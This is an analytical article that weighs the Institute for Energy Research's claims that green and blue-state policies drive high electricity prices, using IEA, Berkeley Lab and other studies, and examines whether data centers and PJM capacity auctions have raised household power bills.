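IER writes that power costs are highest in Western countries that are moving to green technologies. The IEA's figures for Europe largely support the first part of that claim. The average wholesale price in the EU was about $95 per megawatt-hour in 2025, roughly twice the American price. European households paid $322 per megawatt-hour in the first half of the year, 85% more than Americans paid on average in 2025. Energy-intensive industries in the EU paid more than twice as much as their American competitors and over 50% more than those in China and India.

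Policy explains part of the gap. European power plants must buy permits for the carbon dioxide they emit, and the IEA lists higher permit prices among the reasons wholesale electricity prices rose in 2025. Permits averaged about €75 a tonne, 15% more than in 2024. An efficient gas plant emits a little over a third of a tonne per megawatt-hour, so permits add about €27, or $30, to the cost of each megawatt-hour. That is substantial compared with the average price of $95, and it is the clearest support for IER's claim that cap-and-trade raises power prices.

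Taxes and levies also made up 28% of the average EU household electricity price in the first half of 2025, and over 30% in Denmark, Sweden, Germany and Spain. Britain's government decided in November 2025 to cut households' contribution to an older renewable energy scheme by 75% and to end a charge for home energy efficiency. The IEA puts the combined saving at about £150 per household a year, so British bills did include a sizable charge for green policies. Some of Europe's other taxes on electricity, such as the sales tax that households also pay on most goods, have nothing to do with climate policy.

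Network charges, another large item, made up 27% of the EU household price in 2024, after rising by 30% in five years. IER could argue, as it has about the United States, that remote wind and solar farms require more lines. But network charges made up 28% of the EU price in 2019, so they rose slightly less than the rest of the bill.

The IEA wants governments to reduce taxes on electricity, but its reason is nearly the opposite of IER's. Electricity in the EU carries more than twice as much tax per unit of energy as natural gas, and the agency objects that this discourages households from replacing gas boilers with heat pumps. IER is glad that the United States is "moving away from the broad electrification of the economy."

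The second half of IER's claim, that green policies caused Europe's high prices, leaves out the energy crisis. Household prices reached records between 2022 and 2024 in the EU and Britain, but also in Japan and Korea. The IEA attributes the worldwide surge in energy bills to the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The EU, Britain, Japan and Korea all import much of their fuel, while the United States produces its own gas. The war in the Middle East exposed the same difference in spring 2026.

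The Nordic countries are another problem for IER's account. They take part in the EU's carbon market and get much of their electricity from renewable sources, yet their wholesale price in 2025 was about $45, slightly below the American average. IER could reasonably answer that they have a great deal of hydropower, which doesn't depend on the day's weather. But that would narrow the complaint to wind and solar power, and IER blames "green technologies" in general.

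### What the IEA says about American states

The IEA's comparison of industrial electricity prices uses the price in Texas for the United States, so its finding that European industry pays over twice the American price is a comparison with Texas. Texas is a Republican state known for cheap power, but IER has itself called it "the state with the most renewable energy." Cheap power there is evidence against the idea that wind and solar farms must make electricity expensive, whatever it shows about the state's politics.

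The IEA does name states when it discusses household prices. It reports that the national average was 32% higher in 2025 than in 2019, and that prices rose more in "states like" California (68%), New York (47%) and Illinois (38%). All three are blue states with renewable mandates. IER's article doesn't mention these figures, although they are better evidence for its conclusion than anything it took from the report.

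The IEA doesn't compare blue and red states. It gives three examples and no figures for any red state, so readers can't tell whether other blue states had increases below the average or some red states had increases above it. Illinois's increase was only six percentage points above the national figure. The agency also doesn't explain the differences. In its chapter on prices and its pages on the United States, it doesn't blame state renewable mandates or cap-and-trade for high household prices, and the US policies it discusses there are mostly federal, such as the delays to coal plant closures and the phase-out of tax credits.

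IER doesn't claim otherwise in its final paragraph, where it cites "Blue States, High Rates" as the evidence that blue states' policies raised their prices. The case against those policies depends on that study. The IEA's European figures can't substitute for it, because a European carbon permit price of €75 a tonne is a poor guide to what permits cost in California or New York.

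## Do state climate policies explain why power prices differ between states?

State climate policies explain only part of the difference in power prices between states. Renewable mandates and payments for rooftop solar have raised prices in some states, most clearly in California and the Northeast. But independent researchers attribute more of the recent increases there to wildfires, storms, natural gas and spending on the grid. IER reaches a much stronger conclusion in "Blue States, High Rates," the study it relies on for the last step of its argument about *Electricity 2026*.

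### High prices and blue states

In *Blue States, High Rates*, Stevens, Pyle and colleagues (2025) used EIA data to compare states' electricity prices from January to August 2025. They work for IER and for Always On Energy Research, a group that two of them, Isaac Orr and Mitch Rolling, founded. The prices are averages for all customers, including homes, businesses and factories, and the national average was 13.54 cents per kilowatt-hour. They call a state blue if it voted for the Democratic presidential candidate in both 2020 and 2024, red if it voted for the Republican both times, and purple if it switched.

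By this definition, 12 of the 14 contiguous states with above-average prices (86%) are blue, and the other two, Michigan and Pennsylvania, are purple. Eight of the ten states with the lowest prices are red, with New Mexico (blue) and Nevada (purple) as the exceptions. The five most expensive states have passed laws requiring all their power to come from renewable or carbon-free sources eventually. Among the eight red states with low prices, only Nebraska has such a mandate.

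The percentages match the paper's table, and the pattern is strong. The American Energy Alliance wrote that a reader could mistake the price map for a map of the 2024 election. The two maps agree in 41 of the 50 states, with above-average prices where Kamala Harris won or below-average prices where Donald Trump won.

But much of this pattern comes from one region. Ten of the 12 expensive blue states form a block from Maine to Maryland. The other two are California and Illinois, and the price in Illinois was less than a tenth of a cent above the average. A third of the blue states in the contiguous US (Colorado, Minnesota, New Mexico, Oregon, Virginia and Washington) had below-average prices.

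In 2026 the two groups expanded the report into a website, BlueStatesHighRates.com, which ranks all 50 states and the District of Columbia by price. It also compares their renewable standards, rooftop solar rules, utility net-zero pledges and access to natural gas, according to the Highland County Press, an Ohio newspaper. Independent Women, a conservative advocacy group, reports from the new index that 86% of the expensive states are still blue and that nine of the ten cheapest are now red. The newspaper puts the second figure at eight, as in the original report. A tiny change in prices could explain the difference, because Nevada ranked tenth cheapest in the original report with a price only 0.03 cents below that of Texas.

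### Five states

Stevens and colleagues attribute the pattern to state powers. Under the Federal Power Act, states decide which power plants supply their customers, regulate retail prices and can require utilities to buy renewable power. "Expensive electricity is a choice made by state-level officials," Orr said in the Institute for Energy Research's press release (2025). The report gives five states as examples.

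| State | Price per kWh | Compared with US average | The authors' explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 27.05 cents | 100% higher | Renewable mandates, a cap on emissions, rooftop solar payments, nuclear closures, support for electric car charging |
| New York | 21.45 cents | 58% higher | A renewable mandate, carbon permits, the closure of the Indian Point nuclear plant, a fracking ban, blocked gas pipelines and power plant upgrades |
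| Florida | 13.27 cents | 2% lower | Gas for 75% of generation, no aggressive climate mandates |
| Kentucky | 10.68 cents | 21% lower | Coal for 67% of generation and gas for 26% |
| Louisiana | 9.50 cents | 30% lower | Gas for 73% of generation, with plentiful local supply |

The comparison includes only two expensive blue states and three cheaper red ones, so it illustrates the argument but can't test it. Washington or New Mexico would have been a harder test, as would Iowa, Oklahoma or North Dakota. Those three red states get much of their power from wind, and all of them are among the ten cheapest.

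The New York case also has problems. The authors repeat a claim by the Progressive Policy Institute, a center-left think tank, that household electricity prices there rose 36% from 2019 to 2024, "nearly three times faster than the national average." EIA data put the national increase over that period at about 26%, so New York's was about 1.4 times as large. The authors also describe how Governor Kathy Hochul delayed the state's cap-and-trade system because of its expected cost. The delay is reasonable evidence of how the system would affect bills, but the system can't have raised prices in 2025 because it hadn't started. New York was, however, already part of the northeastern cap-and-trade system, the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI).

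The most surprising omission is wildfires in the California case, since the authors praise Florida for keeping prices low despite frequent hurricanes.

### Price levels and price changes

The 86% and 80% figures describe price levels, meaning what customers pay now. A state's price level reflects decades of decisions and accidents, such as dams built in the 1930s or power plants that utilities paid off long ago. Price changes, meaning increases since a particular year, can have quite different causes.

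Vermont's power is expensive, but mostly for reasons that predate 2020. Its average price was 42% above the national one in 2025, yet household prices there rose by only 3.5 cents in the five years to October 2025, less than in Florida (3.8 cents), Texas (3.7 cents) or the country as a whole (4.0 cents). These figures come from *Retail rate trends in the US* (DeCourcey and Saraswat, 2026), a study by the consulting firm Charles River Associates for the Edison Electric Institute, the trade group of investor-owned utilities.

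To show that a policy raised prices, a researcher would at least want to compare prices before and after the state adopted it. Stevens and colleagues don't do this for their five states as a group, so their data are equally consistent with those states having been expensive before they passed climate laws. The independent studies mostly explain changes since 2019, so they would miss any cost that California's first renewable mandate, from 2002, had already added by then.

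Some supporters of IER's report treat price levels and price changes as the same thing. An opinion piece, The Daily Wire's *Why You’re Paying The Price To Live In A Blue State*, presents the 2026 index as showing where energy costs have increased most steeply. The claim is nearly right. In DeCourcey and Saraswat's data, 12 of the 14 states with five-year increases above the national average are blue, again 86%. The exceptions are Ohio and Pennsylvania. IER's pattern therefore also holds for recent increases and needs an explanation.

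### Is it geography?

Access to fuel differs widely between states. Louisiana is a major gas producer and home to Henry Hub, the country's best-known gas market. New England is near the end of the pipeline network, and in winter its power plants compete for gas with homes that need it for heating. At times the region burns imported liquefied natural gas, bought at world prices. In the Northwest, hydropower affects prices more than party does. Washington is blue and neighboring Idaho is red, but both have cheap hydropower and low prices (10.97 and 9.67 cents per kilowatt-hour).

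The amount of electricity each home uses also affects the price. Suppose a utility needs $60 a month per home to pay for its poles and wires. If the average home uses 500 kilowatt-hours a month, this adds 12 cents to the price of each kilowatt-hour, but if it uses 1,000, this adds only 6 cents. Southern homes use a lot of power for air conditioning and electric heating, which spreads fixed costs over more kilowatt-hours but also means that bills can be high even when prices are low. Utility Dive (2026) reports Berkeley Lab's finding that southern states tend to spend a larger share of income on electricity than northern ones, even where their prices are low, although northern households also have to buy gas, propane or oil for heating.

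Population density should help the Northeast, because each mile of line there serves more customers, but land is scarce and construction is expensive.

IER also uses an average for all customers, which favors states with a lot of heavy industry. Factories usually pay much less than homes because they take power at high voltage and don't need the local distribution network. A state with many refineries and chemical plants, such as Louisiana, can therefore have a low average even if its households pay ordinary prices. The average has the opposite effect in Florida, where homes use 54% of the state's electricity, the highest share in the country. Florida's prices therefore compare better with other states' than IER's table suggests.

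Stevens and colleagues reply that geography doesn't account for the gaps. They write that California isn't an isolated island like Hawaii and that its high rates don't come from scarcity. Independent Women makes the same argument by comparing the original thirteen colonies, which had the same legal powers over electricity but ended up with very different prices. Rhode Island, Connecticut and Massachusetts are near the top of the national price ranking, while Virginia, the Carolinas and Georgia are much lower.

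The comparison is weaker than it seems because Rhode Island and Georgia, despite their shared history, have different climates, power markets and pipelines. Virginia is also a blue state, and it has one of the country's more demanding clean energy targets for 2030.

New Hampshire is the most useful of the thirteen states for answering this question. It has one of the region's mildest renewable standards and returned 93% of its RGGI revenue to customers in 2023, yet power there costs 21 cents per kilowatt-hour, almost as much as in New York. Independent Women calls it "the exception that proves the rule" and blames neighboring states for its high prices. New Hampshire buys from the same power market as the rest of New England, and its gas comes through Massachusetts and New York, which have blocked new pipelines for years.

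This is the best version of the reply because it explains New England's gas shortage as partly a political choice. But it implies that a state's own policies may matter less than its location. New Hampshire's price is about 7.5 cents above the national average, and Massachusetts's is 12 cents above. If New Hampshire's price is roughly what power costs in the region under lighter policies, more than half of the gap in Massachusetts comes from conditions the two states share.

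Orr and Rolling, who co-wrote *Blue States, High Rates*, make the point more cautiously in a post about the report on their newsletter, Energy Bad Boys. The post, which has the same title, lists the resource mix alongside public policy among the factors behind a state's prices.

### Four studies of the recent increases

Researchers at Berkeley Lab have done the most systematic work. Wiser, O’Shaughnessy and colleagues (2025), in *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States*, used regression, a statistical method for separating the effects of several causes that operate at once. For the 48 contiguous states they estimated this equation:

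Δp = α + Xβ + γΔp₀ + ε

Here Δp is the change in a state's average price from 2019 to 2024, after inflation, and Δp₀ is the change in the preceding five years. X contains the state's figures for seven possible causes:

- growth in electricity sales
- growth in net-metered solar, most of it on rooftops
- growth in the share of power from large wind and solar farms
- the extra renewable power that state law required, multiplied by its regional cost
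- dependence on natural gas, multiplied by the price of gas
- the change in major power outages
- a marker for California, to capture wildfires and anything else unique to that state

The coefficients in β and γ measure the effect of each cause and of the earlier trend, α is a constant, and ε is whatever the model doesn't explain. The model fits very well, explaining 86% of the variation between states and coming within half a cent of the actual change in 38 of them, but 48 observations are few for so many variables. Renewable standards and rooftop solar grew in many of the same states, so their effects are hard to separate. The model also has no variable for carbon permits.

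The Department of Energy's renewable energy office funded the study, but Orr and Rolling still found much of it useful, as they explain in *The Top Eight Takeaways from the Lawrence Berkeley/Brattle Factors Influencing Electricity Prices*, on Energy Bad Boys.

The other studies rely more on utilities' accounts. *Caught in the Current* (Donohoo-Vallett, King and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research firm Rhodium Group, combines price data with evidence on individual causes. It uses several estimates from Berkeley Lab, so its agreement with the lab's findings is only partly independent. DeCourcey and Saraswat examined utilities' annual financial reports to FERC to find which costs had grown most in California and the Northeast.

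| Cause | Wiser and colleagues | Donohoo-Vallett and colleagues | DeCourcey and Saraswat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewable standards | 0.4 cents in states that needed extra supply | Rising costs in the Northeast and Mid-Atlantic | No estimate |
| Rooftop solar | 1.1 cents for every five percentage points of sales | A significant issue in Maine and California | Nearly $6 billion shifted to other California households in 2024 |
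| Networks | A main source of higher utility costs | Yearly investment in local distribution up 35% since 2019 | Smaller than power purchases in the Northeast |
| Natural gas | 0.9 cents in the ten most exposed states, 2021–2023 | Cause of the 10% national price rise in 2022 | Main cause in the Northeast, through wholesale prices |
| Extreme weather | Most of California's unusual increase | 40% of California's increase | Main cause in California |

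*Retail Electricity Prices in the US* (Buchsbaum 2026), a paper for the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, sorts utility costs into categories for the District of Columbia and the 14 states with the largest recent increases. The categories that grew differ between California, the Northeast and the Mid-Atlantic, while transmission and distribution have made up a rising share of costs over the long term. Utility accounts don't list the costs of renewable standards or rooftop solar subsidies separately, so this method shows what utilities spent money on but not which laws required the spending.

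The same problem affects DeCourcey and Saraswat's conclusion about the Northeast. At one utility there, total costs rose from 18.5 to 22.6 cents per kilowatt-hour between 2019 and 2024, and purchased power accounted for 2.6 cents of the increase. At another, it accounted for 1.3 cents of a 1.8-cent increase. Utilities in the region generally don't own power plants, so they pass market prices on to their customers. But gas plants include the cost of RGGI permits in those prices, so purchased power includes some of the cost of climate policy. DeCourcey and Saraswat also conclude that the increases were largely outside utilities' control. That conclusion favors the trade group that commissioned them, although their cost data come from public filings.

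Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Retail Electricity Price Trends and Drivers* (2026) extends the data to 2025. The consulting firm Brattle, which contributed to the work in both years, writes in *Electricity Price Trends* (2026) that the main findings are largely the same. Utility Dive reports that between 2019 and 2025, prices rose after inflation by more than 6 cents in California, more than 4 cents in Maine, and more than 2 cents in New York, New Jersey, Massachusetts, Maryland, Connecticut and Rhode Island. All eight are blue states. In 2025, California's price fell slightly while prices across much of the Northeast kept rising.

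Falling sales made price increases worse in California, New York and New England, because utilities had to recover their fixed costs from fewer kilowatt-hours. In growing states, Wiser and colleagues found that 10% more demand was associated with prices about 0.6 cents lower.

### California's price in parts

California is IER's most dramatic example, and it has the best data. Its average price in 2025 was 13.5 cents above the national one.

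Wildfires account for a large part of that gap. In 2018 equipment belonging to the utility PG&E sparked the Camp Fire, the deadliest in California's history. Utilities have since spent heavily on clearing vegetation, burying lines and buying liability insurance. Between 2019 and mid-2024, wildfire costs grew from 1.7% to 17% of what the state's three big investor-owned utilities collect from customers. Donohoo-Vallett and colleagues put these costs at 3.3 to 5 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2025.

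That range is consistent with their estimate that wildfires caused 40% of the state's price increase. The price has risen 64% since 2019 to about 27 cents, an increase of roughly 10.5 cents, and 40% of that is a little over 4 cents.

Rooftop solar is the other part with a published cost. California's utility regulator estimates that it shifted nearly $6 billion in costs onto other households in 2024. Stevens and colleagues cite an estimate of $8.5 billion from the state's consumer advocate. California utilities sell roughly 240 TWh a year, so these estimates come to about 2.5 and 3.5 cents per kilowatt-hour.

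| Part of the gap | Cents per kWh |
|---|---|
| Wildfire prevention and insurance | 3.3–5 |
| Costs shifted by rooftop solar | 2.5–3.5 |
| Everything else | 5–8 |
| California's price minus the US average | 13.5 |

"Everything else" includes contracts with wind and solar farms, carbon permits, ordinary grid spending and the effect of low sales per home. Neither IER nor the independent studies break this category down. Climate policy therefore explains at least about a fifth of the gap, through rooftop solar alone. It explains at most about three-quarters, and that would require policy to have caused every cost except wildfires, which is very unlikely.

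IER is therefore right that state policy makes Californians pay more. But when it calls their rates "the predictable outcome of deliberate policy choices," it omits what is probably the largest single cost researchers have measured.

### Which state policies raised prices?

| State policy | Estimated effect, cents per kWh | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Net metering for rooftop solar | 2.6 since 2019 | Maine |
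| | 2.5–3.5 in total | California |
| | About 0.3 since 2019 | Average of the other states |
| Renewable standards | 0.4 from 2019 to 2024 | States that needed extra renewable supply |
| Carbon permits | About 1.4 at June 2026 prices, before rebates | RGGI states |
| Coal plant closures | No increase found | Contiguous states |
| Nuclear closures and blocked pipelines | No estimate | Mainly New York and New England |

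Net metering has the clearest effect on prices. The power a household sends to the grid from its solar panels cancels out power it buys at other times. The household saves the full retail price, including the part that pays for power lines, while the utility saves only the lower cost of generating the power. The utility then has to raise prices for everyone to cover the difference.

Between 2019 and 2025, net-metered solar's share of electricity sales rose by 12 percentage points in Maine, 8 in California and an average of 1.4 in the other states, according to Donohoo-Vallett and colleagues. The table's figures for Maine and the other states apply Wiser and colleagues' coefficient to that growth. Both figures could be too high, because high prices also lead people to install panels. They could also be too low, because Donohoo-Vallett and colleagues cite another estimate in which five percentage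 points of rooftop solar raise prices by 16%, or about 2.2 cents at the national average, which is twice the coefficient used here. Maine and California have since revised their programs.

Orr and Rolling agree with Berkeley Lab about net metering and argue that it benefits wealthier people, who can afford solar panels, at the expense of everyone else. The independent evidence supports IER better on net metering than on any other policy it blames.

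Renewable standards have had a smaller effect. A standard raises costs only when it requires more renewable power than developers would have built anyway. Utilities in the Northeast and Mid-Atlantic pay more because the region has weaker sun and wind and little room for new power lines. The average increase of 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour would add about $3 to the bill of a home that uses 700 kilowatt-hours a month. This finding is less certain than the one for California's wildfires, since Wiser and colleagues found no significant effect from the standards in the five-year periods that ended in 2020, 2021 and 2022.

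Donohoo-Vallett and colleagues chart what utilities pay to comply with these standards. Their figures show the largest increases in New Jersey, Maine and Rhode Island, and New York's increase ranks well below theirs. They also point out that these payments overstate the full cost, because without the standards the same states would probably have burned more gas in 2021 and 2022, when it was expensive.

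Wind and solar farms built without a mandate had no visible effect on prices, and they made up about three-quarters of the growth in wind and solar from 2019 to 2024. Orr and Rolling suspect this result is flawed, because a state can host wind farms while customers in another state pay for the power. That may be true in parts of the Midwest, but it doesn't apply to Texas, whose grid is largely separate from the rest of the country. Wind and solar's share of Texas's power grew by more than 13 percentage points between 2019 and 2025, and the state's average price fell by 0.7 cents after inflation.

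None of the four studies isolates the effect of carbon permits, but permit prices allow a rough estimate. RGGI permits sold for a record $35 a ton in June 2026. An efficient gas plant emits about 0.4 tons per megawatt-hour, so permits at that price add around $14 per megawatt-hour to its costs, or 1.4 cents per kilowatt-hour. Independent Women expects customers in Virginia, which rejoined RGGI in the summer of 2026, to pay $13 a month more, or 1.3 cents per kilowatt-hour for a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month. Permits were cheaper before June 2026, so they had a smaller effect on the 2025 prices in IER's report. States can also return the permit revenue to customers, as New Hampshire mostly does.

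Even at the record permit price, these effects add up to only about 2 cents (1.4 for permits, 0.4 for the renewable standard and 0.3 for rooftop solar), while New York's price is 7.9 cents above the national average. The true total is probably higher, because the figures for the standard and for solar cover only recent years, but those figures would have to be several times too low to support IER's account.

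IER also blames early plant closures. Wiser and colleagues tested coal retirements separately and found that states with more of them tended to have slightly smaller price increases, but the relationship was not statistically significant. Nuclear closures may be different, since plants such as Indian Point had low fuel costs and ran almost constantly, but none of the studies estimates how much its closure cost New Yorkers.

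The most important gap in the evidence is the effect of blocked pipelines on prices. DeCourcey and Saraswat, like the Rhodium researchers, link the Northeast's high prices to a shortage of pipeline capacity, and IER is right that New York refused permission for at least one new pipeline. A new pipeline would have cost money and left the region even more dependent on gas. But if more pipeline capacity would have prevented many of the winter price spikes, state policy is responsible for more of the Northeast's high prices than the table shows.

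## Have data centers raised household power bills?

Data centers probably didn't raise average American power prices before 2025, and may have lowered them slightly. Since June 2025, however, they have made power more expensive in the territory of PJM, the grid operator that covers an area from New Jersey to Illinois. On 19 March 2026, the Institute for Energy Research (IER) released a follow-up study to "Blue States, High Rates." In the press release, IER's president, Tom Pyle, made the broader claim that data centers "are simply not causing higher electricity rates" (Institute for Energy Research, 2026).

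### What IER tested

In *Have Data Centers Driven Up Electricity Prices?*, Pyle and Simmons (2026) combined EIA figures on prices and sales in all 50 states with a count of each state's data centers in 2025. They first found no link between a state's current prices and its number of data centers. The ten states with the most data centers averaged 14.46 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2025, and the other 40 averaged 14.39 cents.

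They then compared price increases, grouping the states once by number of data centers and once by growth in electricity sales.

| Average price increase | Ten states with most data centers | Other 40 states | Faster half by sales growth | Slower half by sales growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2025 | 36.3% | 28.1% | 20.0% | 39.4% |
| 2021–2025 | 26.5% | 21.1% | 15.9% | 28.5% |

Electricity prices rose about half as much in states where sales grew quickly as in states where they didn't, and the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. In the five states where sales fell most (California, Maine, Connecticut, Massachusetts and Hawaii), prices rose by an average of 58%. In the five where sales grew most (North Dakota, New Mexico, Texas, Oregon and Virginia), they rose by an average of 13%. North Dakota's sales grew by 67% while its price fell by 6%.

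Pyle and Simmons attribute this to growing electricity sales, which spread the grid's fixed costs over more kilowatt-hours, and conclude that state policies affect prices more than data centers do.

One of their tables, which divides the states into five groups by sales growth, has faulty labels. The group labeled "0–5%" has an average change of −0.9%, and two other groups also have averages outside their labeled ranges. The error doesn't affect the main result, which compares the faster-growing half of the states with the slower-growing half and doesn't use these groups.

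### Two ways a new customer can change the price

The fixed-cost argument is sound, but it describes only one of two possible effects. Suppose a town uses 100 million kilowatt-hours a year. Its utility spends $10 million a year on plants and lines, regardless of how much electricity the town uses, and 5 cents per kilowatt-hour on fuel, so it has to charge 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Then a data center opens and doubles the town's electricity use.

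| | Plants and lines | Fuel | Sales | Price per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data center | $10 million | $5 million | 100 million kWh | 15 cents |
| The utility has spare capacity | $10 million | $10 million | 200 million kWh | 10 cents |
| The utility has to build more | $30 million | $10 million | 200 million kWh | 20 cents |

The price would stay at 15 cents if the new equipment cost $10 million a year. Serving the data center would then cost $15 million for 100 million kilowatt-hours, or 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the same as the old average. When all customers pay the same price per kilowatt-hour, new demand lowers that price if serving it costs less than the existing average, and raises it if serving it costs more.

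The utility doesn't have to share the costs equally. In the last row, it could charge the data center $25 million for its fuel and the new equipment, and everyone else would still pay 15 cents. So how regulators divide the costs can matter as much as their size.

The IEA takes a similar view in "Are data centres raising electricity prices?", a chapter of its *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026). According to its summary, data centers "do not necessarily raise electricity prices." They can lower prices where a system has surplus supply, especially if they use power steadily, because plants and lines then spend less time idle. But they can trigger expensive investment where supply is tight. They also make planning harder. Developers often ask for a larger grid connection than they need at first and add servers gradually, so a utility can easily build too much or too early.

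*The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and colleagues, 2026), a literature review from Columbia University, explains why the first effect was stronger until recently. From 2019 to 2024, utilities spent most of their grid money on replacing old equipment, which they would have had to do anyway, and new customers helped pay for it. But new power plants and lines have become more expensive, partly because equipment prices have risen and tax credits are ending, so future data centers may cost more to serve than earlier ones did. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, funded the review, but it discusses evidence against the industry at length.

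### What the comparison between states misses

IER's data can't rule out the second effect. Prices rose faster in the ten leading data center states in both periods, and rose eight percentage points more over the decade. The difference isn't statistically significant, so it could be chance, but with only ten states in one group, even a fairly large effect could fall short of significance. A rough calculation from the study's figures gives a plausible range from 3 points slower to 19 points faster. Pyle went further than the study when he said in the press release that prices in these states were not "rising faster than in other states."

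The close match between 14.46 and 14.39 cents is not very informative either. If the average counts each state equally, as it appears to, removing California, which has large wildfire costs, would lower the figure for the data center states by more than a cent, to about 13.1 cents.

A count of data centers is also a poor measure of how much power they use. It gives the same weight to a small server building and to Hyperion, a campus Meta plans to build that would need 5 GW, more than the 4.5 GW capacity of all New Hampshire's power plants. Large states also have more data centers simply because they are large. Better measures would be the share of a state's electricity that goes to data centers and how fast that share has grown.

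The strong result on sales growth isn't really about data centers, because sales also grow when people move to a state or factories open there. High prices can also reduce sales, and rooftop solar both cuts sales and raises prices. Pyle and Simmons recognize this problem of cause and effect when they discuss current prices, since data center developers look for cheap power, but not when they discuss sales.

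Like those in "Blue States, High Rates," the study's prices appear to be averages for all customers. A new data center that pays a lower rate than homes can therefore reduce a state's average price without lowering any household's bill. If homes pay 20 cents per kilowatt-hour and a data center that uses as much power as all of them pays 10, the average falls to 15. Rivera Rivota and colleagues report that residential prices rose by 27% from 2019 to 2024, while commercial and industrial prices rose by 19%.

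The study also contains no test of state policy. For that, Pyle and Simmons rely on a map and their earlier paper. Their explanation of the sales result partly weakens the case against blue states, because any part of the price increase in Connecticut or Massachusetts that came from shrinking sales did not come from renewable mandates.

### Studies of prices before 2025

Better studies nevertheless support IER's claim about past prices. Berkeley Lab and Brattle found smaller price increases where demand grew faster. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit that gets much of its money from power companies, went further by trying to separate the effect of data centers from other causes. According to EPRI's *Have data centers raised your electric bill* (2026), data centers caused average retail rates to "fall modestly." Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Have Data Centers Caused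 Electricity Rate Increases?* says the study covers 2015 to 2024 and is the first to use a causal method for this question.

The consulting firm E3 reviewed more than ten studies and found no historical evidence that data centers had raised household costs under existing rates. The Data Center Coalition reported this finding in a press release, *New Report Finds No Evidence Data Centers are Driving Higher Residential Electricity* (2026). The coalition is an industry group with an obvious interest in the answer, but the finding agrees with other research.

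The benefit to other customers seems to have been small. Rivera Rivota and colleagues cite an estimate that a typical 100-megawatt data center paid about $3.4 million more in 2025 than it cost to serve. For a utility with a million customers, that is $3.40 per customer. They also cite a more optimistic estimate for the California utility PG&E, that each gigawatt of new data centers cuts household bills by 1% to 2%, so the 10 gigawatts planned there could cut them by more than 10%. The larger figure assumes the tenth gigawatt would be as cheap to serve as the first. PG&E's grid runs at only 45% of its capacity on average, which leaves room for growth, but the spare capacity won't necessarily be where the data centers are or available when demand peaks.

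National and state averages can hide local increases. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *Don't Blame the Data Centers* reports a study by Angela Ryu and Shon Hiatt of the University of Southern California, who examined wholesale prices at individual points on the grid. In the year after a location's first data center opened, the part of the price that reflects congested lines rose by $2.30 per megawatt-hour, or 0.23 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the supplier passed on the full increase, a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would pay $2.30 more each month. Rivera Rivota and colleagues cite a larger difference, with local wholesale prices up to 20% higher near data centers than in places more than 150 miles away. That comparison shows only an association, since developers also build near cities, where lines are often congested anyway.

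Virginia has more data centers than any other state, but its electricity prices stayed fairly flat as demand surged, according to E&E News' *What AI data centers do — and don’t do — to electricity prices*. Analysts for the state legislature concluded in 2024 that Virginia's rates divided costs fairly between data centers and other customers. But they warned that further growth would probably raise costs for everyone, because the state would need new infrastructure and more imported power.

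Data centers may have begun to raise household power bills. Rivera Rivota and colleagues report that average electricity prices in Virginia and Texas rose faster than inflation in 2025 after earlier declines, although natural gas was also more expensive that year.

### PJM's capacity auctions

The best evidence that data centers have raised bills comes from PJM. PJM pays power plants for the electricity they generate and also pays them to be available in a future year, which runs from June to May. It forecasts that year's peak demand, adds a reserve and holds an auction. The most expensive offer it needs largely sets the price for every plant, as in the wholesale energy market.

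A small increase in demand can therefore cost other customers a great deal. Suppose they need 100 units of capacity, available at $1 each, and a data center needs ten more. If the only capacity left costs $3 a unit, all 110 units sell for $3 each. The data center pays $30, and the other customers pay $300 instead of $100.

Something similar happened in PJM when demand forecasts rose and new supply did not keep up. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), a report from New Jersey's utility regulator, gives the prices.

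| Year of delivery, June to May | Price per megawatt per day | Limited by a temporary cap |
|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | $28.92 | No |
| 2025–26 | $269.92 | No |
| 2026–27 | $329.17 | Yes |
| 2027–28 | $333.44 | Yes |
| 2028–29 | $325.00 | Yes |

PJM agreed to the cap with Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro. Utility Dive, citing an analysis by PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, reported that without the cap the price for 2027–28 would have been close to $530 and that auction would have cost $9.9 billion more.

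The monitor estimates data centers' share of the cost by calculating what each auction would have cost without them in the demand forecast. Its president, Joseph Bowring, told Utility Dive in July that data centers were responsible for $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in the latest auction, or 38%. Over the last four auctions, they added $29.4 billion, or 46% of the total. The cap also limited how far data centers could push up the price, so their effect would have been larger without it.

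Most of that money was for data centers that did not yet exist. In the three auctions before July, the monitor attributed $23.1 billion to data centers, including $21.3 billion for forecast demand beyond what existing data centers used, according to figures in Energy Central. If developers cancel or delay those projects, other customers will have paid higher prices for capacity that nobody needed.

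High prices have so far attracted few new power plants. The July auction secured 138,318 megawatts, of which only 525 came from new plants and upgrades, according to a press release from PJM (2026). The total was 6,831 megawatts short of PJM's reliability requirement. The New Jersey report attributes the lack of investment to uncertainty about how much data centers will grow and about PJM's plans to reform the market.

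Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) argue in *Full of Cold Air* that bills rose mainly because of PJM's auction design and the way it models supply and demand. They estimate that modeling errors alone cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells its own model of the grid, so it benefits from criticism of PJM's. They and Bowring could both be right, because data centers added demand and a badly designed auction could have made the resulting price increase larger than necessary. In that case, their estimates would partly overlap, and adding them together would count some of the same dollars twice.

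### How the cost reaches household bills

PJM charges electricity suppliers for capacity based on how much their customers use when demand peaks, and the suppliers pass the charge on. A home that draws two kilowatts at the peak accounts for about $20 a month when the capacity price is $325 per megawatt-day, compared with less than $2 at $28.92. The home also pays for a share of the reserve.

PJM notes that its $16.4 billion auction total is not the same as the cost to customers, because some suppliers own power plants or have long-term contracts. Virginia's largest utility owns many plants, which partly protects its customers from auction prices. Households in New Jersey and Maryland are more exposed because their utilities generally buy the power they deliver.

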